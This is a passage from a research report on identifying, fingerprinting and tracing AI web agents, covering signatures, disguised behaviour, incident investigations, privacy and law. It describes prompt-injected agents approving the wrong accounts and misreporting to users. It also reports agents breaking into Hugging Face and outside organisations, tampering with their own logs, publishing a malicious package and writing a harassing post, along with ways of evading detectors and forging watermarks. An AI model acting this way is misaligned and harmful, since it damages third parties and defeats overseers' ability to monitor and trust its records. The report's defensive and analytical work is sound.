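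If the list named only the program, it would not stop an agent from approving access to the wrong account. In another test, the user's task named one account, but the page requested access to a different one. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 noticed the difference and refused in all eight.

The airline could make this kind of check with Ana's delegation token, and the experiment is good evidence for putting it there. However, this depends on the list being correct. Hossen's software produced the list from a few fixed task wordings, which is much easier than interpreting whatever Ana types. An attacker can also stay within the limits, or steer the agent to a part of the site that doesn't check them.

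Confirmation can catch some of these cases, but only if a person gives it. Hossen tried a version of the approval page that asked the reader to review the details first. This made no difference because the agent was reading the page, and it pressed the button in every undefended run. The airline would do better to ask Ana on her phone, through a channel the assistant does not control.

The message should also come from the airline. In 49 of the 53 approval attacks that the service blocked, the agent told the user in its final report to approve the request. In two others, it said the approval had gone through. If Ana relied on her assistant's account, she might press the button herself.

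The confirmation should also apply to one exact transaction. Blackburn and colleagues, whose company sells such a system, propose tying a person's approval to a digest of the payee, amount and other details, so that any later change requires a new approval. Their system would let an agent act alone within set limits and ask a person when it crosses one, for instance by paying somebody new. Ana would then see fewer requests and be less likely to approve them without reading.

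### Disguised behaviour

A fingerprint has no secret key, so an agent can change it by acting differently. The accuracy figures from the browsing experiments are for agents that were not trying to do this. Wang and colleagues conclude that the seven products they tested did not actively evade detection.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested two ways to disguise an agent, one of which was to add random delays between its actions. Their classifier relied heavily on timing, and its score fell sharply as the delays grew. Retraining it on delayed visits restored most of its accuracy, because it then gave more weight to what the agents did, such as how widely they spread their clicks and how often they followed links.

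In one experiment, giving four models the same fixed procedure for shopping on Amazon reduced the differences in how they searched and browsed.

| Visits used for training | F1 on ordinary visits | F1 on visits with the fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| Fixed procedure | Not reported | 0.955 |
| Half of each | 0.889 | 0.910 |

Guessing among four models would score about 0.25, so the disguise removed most but not all of the classifier's advantage over chance. Retraining restored the score. The classifier trained on both disguised and ordinary visits handled both well, so a website could use it to recognise both kinds of agent.

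The researchers could label every visit because they had created the disguise themselves. An airline might not know that an agent had changed its behaviour, let alone which visits to use as examples. Lugoloobi and colleagues accept that the classifier's owner would need to collect more data if the procedure were private or changed over time. They also assumed that the site already knew the visitor was an agent, so the experiment tested how well one model can hide among others, not how well it can pass for a person.

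Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that disguising both an agent's browser and its behaviour passed every check they tested, but that either disguise alone remained detectable. They also found that the timing between actions could still help defenders.

### Imitating another agent

Hiding an agent's identity is different from framing another agent. A scalper who wanted the airline to blame Ana's assistant would need an agent that acts like that assistant in particular. None of the three browsing experiments tested this kind of imitation.

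The closest evidence comes from *AgentTrace* (2026), which studied models instructed to pass themselves off as GPT-4o. Methods based on writing style often misidentified them as GPT-4o. AgentTrace instead uses the errors an agent first runs into and the order of the steps it takes to repair them. It identified the real model with 96 per cent accuracy. Counting the repair steps but ignoring their order gave 77 per cent.

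This suggests that a prompt can change how a model writes more easily than how it solves problems. But the imitators had only a prompt, and an opponent who trained a model on recordings of another agent might imitate it better. The airline would also have much less evidence than AgentTrace uses, since a booking form may produce no errors for the agent to repair.

An operator could make its agent harder to imitate by adding a hidden mark to the agent's behaviour. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a watermark in which a secret key influences the agent's choices among possible actions. Whoever holds the key can later look for the resulting pattern in a copied log, for instance after a disputed purchase like Ana's.

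Hiding such marks is not enough to make them safe. The same paper cites an attack on watermarked text in which the attacker queried a model until they had roughly worked out its watermark's rules, then produced fake watermarked text. The attack cost under 50 dollars and succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average. An observer might learn a behavioural mark in a similar way if its key stayed the same for months, while a new key for each session would give them less to learn from.

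### When a claimed name doesn't match

A forger has to get every visible detail right, because a single mistake can expose the forgery. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research that caught many bots this way. The bots used the names of ordinary browsers but opened encrypted connections the way simple download programs do. AutoGen made the same kind of mistake by sending two headers with different browser names, as did ChatGPT Agent by using a Windows shortcut on a supposed Mac.

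A mismatch in these comparisons suggests that the visitor is using a false name, but a visitor whose details all agree may be genuine or a careful fake.

Multiplying the odds of passing each check gives the wrong answer, because the checks are not independent. If they were, a fake with a 30 per cent chance of passing each of three checks would pass all three less than 3 per cent of the time. But an agent that runs in real Chrome has the right connection, headers and settings all at once, so passing one check makes it likely to pass the others.

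Honest visitors can also produce a mismatch, for instance when an employer's proxy decrypts their traffic. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to ask for a signature or confirmation, but not to cancel a ticket.

### Agents that show nothing

Removing a signature takes no skill, because signing is voluntary. Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern don't take part in Web Bot Auth, and Wang and colleagues add that agents that do can choose which requests to sign.

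Current website rules can give operators a reason to stop signing their agents' requests. When Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's controls, the only agent that failed to finish its tasks was Manus, which is also in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. They think Cloudflare blocked Manus because it identified itself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes how sites could reverse this incentive by giving identified agents more access and restricting anonymous ones.

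If an airline's site rejects requests with invalid signatures but treats unsigned ones as coming from ordinary customers, a fraudster whose forged signature fails can leave it out. Important protections, such as a confirmation before an expensive purchase, therefore have to apply to unsigned requests too.

According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an agent in the user's own browser is nearly impossible to distinguish from the user. The browsing experiments showed that this was too pessimistic for the agents of early 2026, but it may prove right for agents that imitate human behaviour well.

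### What attack and defence cost

Kang and colleagues did not test MARK, their fingerprinting system, against an opponent who adapts to it, and leave that for future work. Instead, they estimate how hard each kind of evidence would be to fake. They argue that human behaviour would be fairly hard to fake because small details, such as how long a person stays on a page, are difficult to reproduce. Request timing and headers would be moderately hard. The connection fingerprint would be the hardest, because the attacker would have to alter the browser's encryption software.

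That last estimate fits a simple scraper that has to pretend to be a browser, but not an assistant running in real Chrome, which has Chrome's connection fingerprint from the start. Kang and colleagues' review of earlier research also mentions public software that can imitate the opening message of other programs. Connections are therefore probably easier to fake than behaviour. Kang and colleagues acknowledge, though, that their system could not identify an agent that imitated a person perfectly.

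| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fake name | Nothing | An address or signature check |
| Copied signature | One unencrypted request | Signatures that cover more and expire sooner, or a shared record of nonces |
| Stolen key | A way into the operator's systems | Fast detection, then a wait until sites refresh their copies |
| Hijacked agent | A few sentences on a page that the agent reads | A check of important actions against the user's limits |
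| Disguised behaviour | A new prompt, or slower visits | Fresh examples of the disguised agent |
| No signature | Nothing | A classifier, and patience with its false alarms |

Disguises have drawbacks for the attacker, though often minor ones. An agent that waited a random time of up to five seconds before each of 50 actions would take about two minutes longer, which hardly matters for one booking but would slow a scraper badly.

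A defender can retrain in seconds, but collecting the examples took Lugoloobi and colleagues days and thousands of dollars. Later updates could cost less, since under a third of the training visits gave nearly the full accuracy. But the researchers tested only two harnesses and two websites, so an airline would need examples from its own pages, and more whenever a popular agent changed. A small airline probably can't spread that cost over many customers the way a bot-detection company can.

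Checking a purchase against Ana's limit costs very little by comparison, and it doesn't become more expensive as disguises improve.

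## How have real incidents been traced to an agent and its operator?

In the experiments on browsing agents, the researchers sent each visitor themselves, so they knew who was responsible for it. The victim of a real incident does not know this at first. This section compares four cases from 2025 and 2026 by what the victim saw, what suggested an agent, which evidence led to the responsible party, who held that evidence, and how long the search took.

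### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request with a small speed improvement, and he closed it. The account replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words, signed MJ Rathbun, that accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

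Willison (2026) noticed that the account's profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which suggested OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. The account also described itself as an OpenClaw agent. A person could fake both clues, and 404 Media warned in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that people had posed as agents on Moltbook.

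The account's timestamps were better evidence. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh explains that Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract them from GitHub. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the attack eight hours in. One person could hardly keep that up, so a program was almost certainly doing most of the work. But the operator could have sent it instructions at any point, so the timestamps don't show who decided to attack Shambaugh. He also plotted the activity by hour of the day, but the agent often responded to other people, so the plot mostly reflected when Americans use GitHub.

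The agent's own account was no help, because in one comment it wrote both that its operator had given it new guidance after the incident and that it had deployed itself.

Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and proposed a test to exclude impostors. The claimant would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Like a web signature, this would prove control of an account without revealing the claimant's name.

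Six days after the attack, someone anonymously came forward as the agent's operator. They told Shambaugh that the agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and that they had switched between models from several companies, so no company saw everything it did. They probably were the operator, because they could publish on the agent's blog and their copy of its personality file matched the one the agent had posted, apart from some missing lines at the end.

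The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and said their typical instructions to the agent were "you respond, dont ask me". In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Some of his evidence that the agent acted on its own comes from the operator, who had a reason to play down their part.

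Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them, and the operator's name has not become public. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server, which probably held the fullest record of what happened.

Other companies may have been able to find one. GitHub presumably had the account's email address, and the server's host presumably had its customer's details. A model company that still had its logs could also have searched them for the account that generated the 1,100-word attack. Nobody has reported such a search.

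### How two investigations met at Hugging Face

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into its servers. It inferred this from many thousands of actions spread across a swarm of short-lived computing environments and from signs of a harness built for security research.

Hugging Face had better evidence than most victims because, during the attack, its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base. The company's later timeline, quoted at length in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, describes how investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and matched them with Hugging Face's own logs. Yet on 16 July the company still did not know which model had driven the agents, or whether it was hosted or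 downloaded. It reported the break-in to the police without knowing who was responsible.

The agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI did not know that the agents had entered Hugging Face, and on 17 July it contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's security staff to odd activity in its research systems, which they traced to an ExploitGym run. They then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1 in its technical report. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and the two companies found three matches:

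- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, because its own investigation had found that the attacker took them.
- The same Organization 1 account appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.
- So did the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, a store of software packages that the agents had misused to reach the internet.

An attacker could plant a network name to mislead investigators, but all three matches together make another explanation unlikely. The stolen credentials happened to work like the reference codes that Chocron and colleagues propose planting so that a provider can search for them.

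On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models as the source. The companies had made the connection 11 days after the first action Hugging Face reconstructed and a week after the last.

Tracing the attack could have taken much longer. OpenAI had the relevant records throughout, but nobody had searched them for an attack on an outside company. On 27 June, before the break-in, a monitoring tool reported agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. The alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. If those agents had been harder to detect, the stolen credentials might have stayed unnoticed in the Organization 1 account.

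### From the company to the individual agent

OpenAI's logs also let investigators ask which models and instances had taken part. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board.

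METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing without its usual safeguards.

Agents signed their messages with names they had made up, such as PHASEONE10841, so the investigators traced messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. To check whether their collection was missing any agents, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the collection had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Much of this matching would have been unnecessary if the harness had attached an instance ID to every message.

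Agents had tampered with the record of their own actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent. In one case, the transcript shows a command that should print REAL, but the output is SPOOFTEST because a hidden command ran instead. All the tampering METR found consisted of small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler cases. Some transcripts were also missing a little activity, often because the agent's computing environment had been reset. An operator that wants to use its logs as evidence has to keep them where its agents cannot alter them.

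METR also depended on the company it was investigating. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the seven questions in scope, supplied the data, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. There was so much data that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, read much of it, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Hugging Face's own logs are an independent check on the break-in, but not on how the agents divided the work.

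### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had entered the systems of outside organisations. A misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated tests to the internet.

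Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. In one of those incidents, a model had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

In the most public of the three incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public store of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security software automatically removed it. The model had registered its PyPI account with an address from a free, disposable email service, so an outside investigator who traced the package to that account would probably have got no further.

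Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, in a set that the search had overlooked. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This second search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. A provider that reports finding nothing may therefore have searched the wrong records, and a victim has no way to check.

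The transcripts showed which model had acted and in which test run, but not why. In July Anthropic wrote, based on the models' written reasoning, that they had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation as too strong in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the PyPI run with clearer signs that the target was real and the model mostly carried on. The researchers now attribute the model's behaviour to recklessness and a biased reading of the evidence.

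Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since added a classifier that detects unexpected internet access during a test, blocks it and alerts a person. If the classifier works as intended, staff would learn of such an incident within minutes.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident on 4 August, this time involving an agent it was operating itself. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

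### A spying campaign traced through accounts

In these tests the company that made the model usually ran the agent too, so it did not have to identify a customer. Anthropic did have to in a case of deliberate misuse that it reported in November 2025. In mid-September its staff noticed suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code, its coding agent. The users had told Claude that they worked for a security firm, and they split their attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless. They targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few.

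Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The attackers relied mainly on publicly available hacking tools, so a victim's logs might not have shown that Claude was involved, but Anthropic could read the attackers' instructions to Claude.

Anthropic also concluded, with high confidence, that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Account records are weaker evidence of who was responsible, because they connect requests to an account, and perhaps accounts to one another, but a spy can register under a false name. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could use to check its conclusion.

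### What the provider records settled

| | Matplotlib | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Spying campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim saw | A code submission, then a hostile post | Thousands of actions on its servers | Nothing, at the two organisations reached first | Mostly ordinary hacking tools |
| What suggested an agent | 59 hours of steady activity | Speed, volume and traces of a harness | Transcripts | Requests to Claude |
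| What led to the responsible party | The operator's own statement | Matching credentials, account and network name | Transcripts | Account records |
| Who held that evidence | The operator | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Time taken | Six days to an anonymous operator; no public name | 11 days from the first reconstructed action | About three months for the earliest of the first three; about seven for the fourth | About ten days from detection |

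In three of the four cases, provider records were the first evidence to identify a responsible party. In one of those three, Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack and the network name of one of OpenAI's servers, but these had not shown who was responsible.

These cases support provider records less strongly than they appear to. In the Hugging Face case and the four incidents Anthropic found in its own tests, the provider was also the operator. Only in the spying campaign did a provider have to trace a customer, and the public has to rely on Anthropic's word for the last step. The public also rarely hears about failed searches. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could confirm the connection only by comparing its own records with the victim's.

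Nobody is known to have searched provider records in the matplotlib case, so it doesn't show that they are ineffective. It does show that an operator can easily weaken them by switching between model companies. Each company then has only part of the record, and an investigator has to persuade several of them to search. Settling the Cloudflare and Perplexity dispute would have needed similar cooperation.

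### When the operator runs a downloaded model

When an operator runs a downloaded (open-weight) model on its own hardware, no model company has logs to search. Hugging Face ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines during its investigation, because safeguards on commercial models had wrongly flagged the investigators as attackers and blocked them from analysing the attack logs. Staff wrote that one advantage was that none of the data left their systems. An attacker could also keep its data private by running a model locally.

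If the spies had used a downloaded model, Anthropic could not have noticed them, banned their accounts or warned their targets. A search for the text of the attack on Shambaugh would also have found nothing if a downloaded model had written it. Shambaugh also points out that safety measures at the large AI companies do nothing about models running on people's own computers.

The operator may still have records. METR's investigators worked from transcripts that OpenAI kept as the operator of the test, and a company testing a downloaded model could keep similar ones. Honest operators can therefore investigate their own agents whichever model they use, but a dishonest one can delete everything, as the matplotlib operator did with the virtual machine. With a hosted model, there is a second set of records that the operator cannot delete.

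Without those records, investigators have to rely on the companies whose services the agent used. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used a rented machine, an account at Organization 1 and public websites for storing text, and the matplotlib agent used GitHub and a rented server. These companies may hold payment details, login addresses or leftover files, as they would for a human attacker. Hugging Face got its best evidence from the outside machine, which its staff reached while the agents' logs were still there.

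## Who should control agent identity, and what does it cost in privacy and openness?

Companies could trace the incidents of 2025 and 2026 because they held records about agents and the people using them. Signatures and fingerprints would give a few companies more of these records and some control over which agents can use a website.

### Who decides which agents get in?

The case for signatures is strongest for small operators. Under the older methods, Ana's travel assistant would need its own block of IP addresses before a site could recognise it reliably, and a start-up that rents cloud browsers has none. With Web Bot Auth, the start-up needs only a domain, a key and some code. In the minutes of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth BOF* (2025), a meeting held before the working group existed, Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare gives the aims as a method that small sites can afford and a design that avoids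 "choke points, both for authorization and business decisions".

Opponents fear that choke points will appear anyway, because most sites will leave the checking to the company that already relays or protects their traffic. Suppose a student builds an assistant that compares train and plane fares. She can sign its requests for almost nothing, but she also has to get a handful of large networks to accept her key. If one refuses, her assistant may be blocked from every site behind that network that keeps the standard settings, even though none of the sites' owners chose to block it.

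When Cloudflare introduced its category for signed agents in August 2025, critics objected to developers having to apply to one private company for a place on its list. Cloudflare's position is that the protocol is open and that site owners decide whom to admit. SeatGeek does check ChatGPT's signatures with its own software, but an owner who never opens the settings page in effect lets Cloudflare decide. The registry format that Cloudflare's Meunier helped to write would let anyone publish a list of agents, but this would help the student only if the large networks accept other people's lists.

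The IETF group retreated somewhat on this point between its draft and approved charters. Its *DRAFT Charter* stated that the architecture "should not introduce any new 'choke points' around the identity of non-browser clients", and asked for particular attention to barriers facing new bots and sites. The approved charter omits both sentences. It commits the group to considering the extra burden on bots and websites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks", and leaves the effects on the web's openness to a guide that was due in August 2026. The slides of the IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter* presentation report that the group still had no clear view of its scope after its first meeting.

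The charter also puts tracking bots' reputations out of scope. That keeps the IETF from designing a central blacklist, but site operators will still want to know which signed agents behave well, and the companies that see the most traffic are best placed to tell them.

### An identifier that holds Ana responsible can also follow her

An airline that wants to block only a customer who keeps reserving and cancelling seats needs an identifier for that person. If a hotel, a pharmacy and a job site received the same identifier, they could combine their records of that person.

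Websites already track people, but Flanagan argues that agents could expose more, because they may carry a person's goals and constraints as well as their clicks. Visits to several airline sites reveal much less about someone than a request for a cheap flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of that information, but several could piece it together if they could match the agent's visits.

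Delegation tokens have a version of this problem even when only one company is involved. The token that prevents Ana from being charged for a 900-euro seat also shows the airline that she would pay up to 200 euros. If the fare is 150 euros, the airline learns that it could have charged more. Ana could avoid this by leaving the limit with her payment company, which would refuse a larger charge without showing the airline her limit.

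Meunier and Major's advice not to tie signing keys to individuals protects Ana as long as her assistant has many customers. If 50,000 people use it, the hotel and the airline can learn very little from an assistant.example signature about which of them is visiting. But if someone runs an agent at home and signs its requests from their own domain, every site that receives the signature can recognise them, because nobody else uses that domain. The people who gain most from being able to sign without a large company's help are therefore also the easiest to track.

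Cloudflare's Hashed User ID deals with the abusive customer better, because two sites cannot use it to match their records. But every site that uses it depends on Cloudflare, which sees the username when it computes the ID.

Rijo quotes Cloudflare's Intermediation Principle, under which the relationship between a site and its users should survive when an agent comes between them. Cloudflare uses it to argue that sites must be able to hold an agent's user accountable. The principle should also protect users' privacy. Ana can look up fares in her own browser without giving her name, so an agent that looks them up for her shouldn't have to give it either.

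### Anonymous credentials

An anonymous credential lets a visitor prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, describe how bots could use one. Ana's assistant would go through these steps:

1. Its operator registers with an anchor, an organisation that checks bots against a published policy. The policy might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of 100 dollars. The anchor then signs an endorsement.
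2. On its first visit to the airline, the assistant sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it holds a valid endorsement from that anchor without revealing the endorsement.
3. The proof includes a nullifier, a value tied to the endorsement, the airline's domain and the current time period. If the assistant tries to enrol again in the same period, the same value appears and the airline refuses.
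4. The airline, or a company working for it, issues a credential that is good for a fixed number of requests.

The airline can then cap each bot's requests without being able to link its visits. Rescorla and Barnes compare this with the uses that Nottingham (2026) lists in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*.

| What a site may want to do | With signatures | With anonymous credentials |
|---|---|---|
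| Limit how much each bot requests | Yes | Yes |
| Admit only bots that meet a condition, such as non-profit status | Yes, if the site knows who meets it | Yes, if the anchor checks it |
| Admit or block one particular bot | Yes | No |
| Review what one bot did last month | Yes | No |
| Compare one bot's visits with another site's records | Yes | No |

The missing abilities in the lower rows are deliberate, because Rescorla and Barnes want to make it hard for sites to discriminate against individual bots. If the student's assistant and Ana's came under the same anchor, an airline that disliked price-comparison tools could not single out the student's. But the airline also couldn't find out which assistant bought the disputed seat, so the scheme suits searching better than buying.

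A limit on requests per credential is only as strong as the anchor's entry requirements. Suppose each credential allows 100 requests a day and a scraper wants to make 5,000. It needs 50 registrations, which would cost 5,000 dollars at 100 dollars each. It could then use the same 50 at every other site that trusts the anchor. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge this problem and add that some attacks, such as trying stolen passwords on many accounts, become harder to spot.

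The scheme also moves the question of who acts as gatekeeper to the anchors, without settling it. Having few anchors would be convenient for bot operators, because each extra one means another registration. A company that hosts many sites could act as its own anchor and bar a bot from all of them, but it could not easily bar the bot from one customer's site and admit it to another.

Anonymity also depends on how many bots share an anchor. If a site accepted a separate anchor for each narrow category, a visitor might be one of only three or four possible bots, and its IP address or fingerprint could then identify it. The proposal is an early draft and, according to its text, has not had significant security analysis.

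### What fingerprinting does to everyone else

An operator can choose not to sign, but the airline's script collects a typing rhythm from everyone, and neither the operator nor Ana can avoid having one. To find the 200 agent sessions among the 10,000 a day in the earlier example, the airline would also record the clicks and keystrokes in 9,800 sessions by people. Visitors would have no simple way to notice, and the same measurements that separate agents from people can help to tell people apart.

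The mistakes would also affect some people more than others. People with certain disabilities use software that fills in fields, moves between buttons without a mouse or turns speech into text, and some of the resulting behaviour resembles an agent's. Suppose that 98 of the 9,800 human sessions involve such software, and that the detector wrongly flags 30 per cent of them but only 0.7 per cent of the others. It then flags about 29 of the 98 and 68 of the remaining 9,702. The overall false-alarm rate is still about 1 per cent, so the detector would look accurate to the airline while stopping nearly a third of these customers. The browsing experiments included far too few people to measure such a rate.

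More accurate detection would not remove this harm, because the agent may itself be an assistive tool. Flanagan gives the example of someone who uses an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. If a site correctly detects that agent and blocks it, the person loses access.

Hostile sites can also use fingerprints to match their misleading text to the visitor's model, as Lugoloobi and colleagues warned. Suppose half of an attacker's visitors use one model and half use another, and the attacker has a text suited to each. Each text works 90 per cent of the time on the model it suits and 20 per cent of the time on the other. Showing everyone the same text works 55 per cent of the time. If the attacker guesses the model correctly three times in four and picks the text to match, the rate rises to 72.5 per cent.

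The real gain could be much smaller, because recognition fell close to chance when the harness changed. But an attacker can tolerate more wrong guesses than the airline can, because each one means only a failed attempt for the attacker, while the airline may cancel a customer's ticket by mistake.

### What the law requires

Laws on disclosure mostly protect people who are talking to a machine. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers whose AI systems interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The article also requires AI-generated text, images and sound to be marked so that software can detect them. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

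When the assistant fills in the airline's booking form, it interacts with a server, and Ana already knows that she is using AI, so Article 50 seems to require no disclosure to the airline. If the assistant argued about a refund with an employee in the airline's chat window, the employee would have to be able to tell that it was an AI system, but the assistant wouldn't have to name its operator or the customer it acted for.

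American states have taken a similar approach. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote. Utah requires businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks. Maine's 2025 law covers chatbots used in trade that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are human. None of these laws gives a website a general right to know whether a visitor is an agent.

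Amazon has tried to obtain something like that right through the courts. It sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 over the company's AI browser, Comet. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon called it computer fraud for an agent to shop for a person without disclosing that it was an agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, says Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent line that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

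Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 a district judge found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and barred Comet from the store. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that an appeals court suspended the order a week later, before it took effect.

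On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order. Comet sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but the user's own browser sends every request to Amazon. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and cannot be the "whoever" in the law. They also held that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's servers, so the customer had. They worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminals for using an AI browser.

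The court distinguished an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that had itself caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the decision is narrow. It covers only "access" under the hacking laws, on these facts, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what its assistant does.

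The civil-liberties group ACLU (2026) and its partners had urged this outcome, arguing that journalists and researchers rely on automated tools to examine online platforms and that a broad reading of the law would discourage them. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) also filed a brief supporting Perplexity. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that site owners are entitled to guard against rogue agents and are in the best position to do it, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, in the most recent ruling in the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's August opinion that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

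The decision depends heavily on where the agent runs. Ropes & Gray advise that an agent is less likely to raise problems under the hacking law if the user's device contacts the site, but might be treated differently if the agent's own servers do. Ana's assistant works from a rented cloud browser, so its legal position is less certain. Developers therefore have a legal reason to put agents inside the user's browser, where they are hardest to identify.

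Amazon can still use contract law, since the judges noted that their ruling does not stop it from regulating access through its terms of service. LinkedIn failed to show that the company hiQ had broken the hacking law by scraping public profiles, but later won $500,000 and a permanent ban because hiQ had breached its user agreement. In comments published alongside McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if sites enforce such terms strictly, ordinary people may have to check whether they have permission before using a tool on each site they visit. He also sees why the law might support a site that has stated its wishes as clearly as Amazon did.

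Amazon has since turned to contract law in an amended complaint against Perplexity, filed on 21 September, which also accuses the company of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, and showing Muse's users a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching Amazon's conditions. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' passwords, though Meta had already said that Muse cannot see them. If Muse does not identify itself, Amazon must be recognising it some other way, perhaps by its addresses or behaviour.

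Amazon argues that agents should respect a shop's wish not to take part, just as food-delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. But Amazon also has a commercial interest, and has complained to reporters that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. If an agent identifies itself so that a shop can guard against fraud, the shop can also use that identity to block it for comparing prices. Nothing in Web Bot Auth allows the first use while preventing the second.

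### Judging what an agent does instead of who it is

Some critics think that identifying agents answers the wrong question. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity layer will let a site see who is visiting but won't help it decide whether to let them in. On this view, the airline should look at what a visitor is trying to do, or limit what any visitor can do. It could cap the seats one visitor may hold, ask for confirmation above a certain price, and slow down anyone who searches too fast, whether person or agent.

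Good evidence supports limits. Hossen's test website stopped a hijacked agent by checking its requests against the user's task, without needing to recognise the model or the operator. With limits, the airline also doesn't have to guess whether a screen-reader user is a bot, and the student's assistant can search as freely as Ana's.

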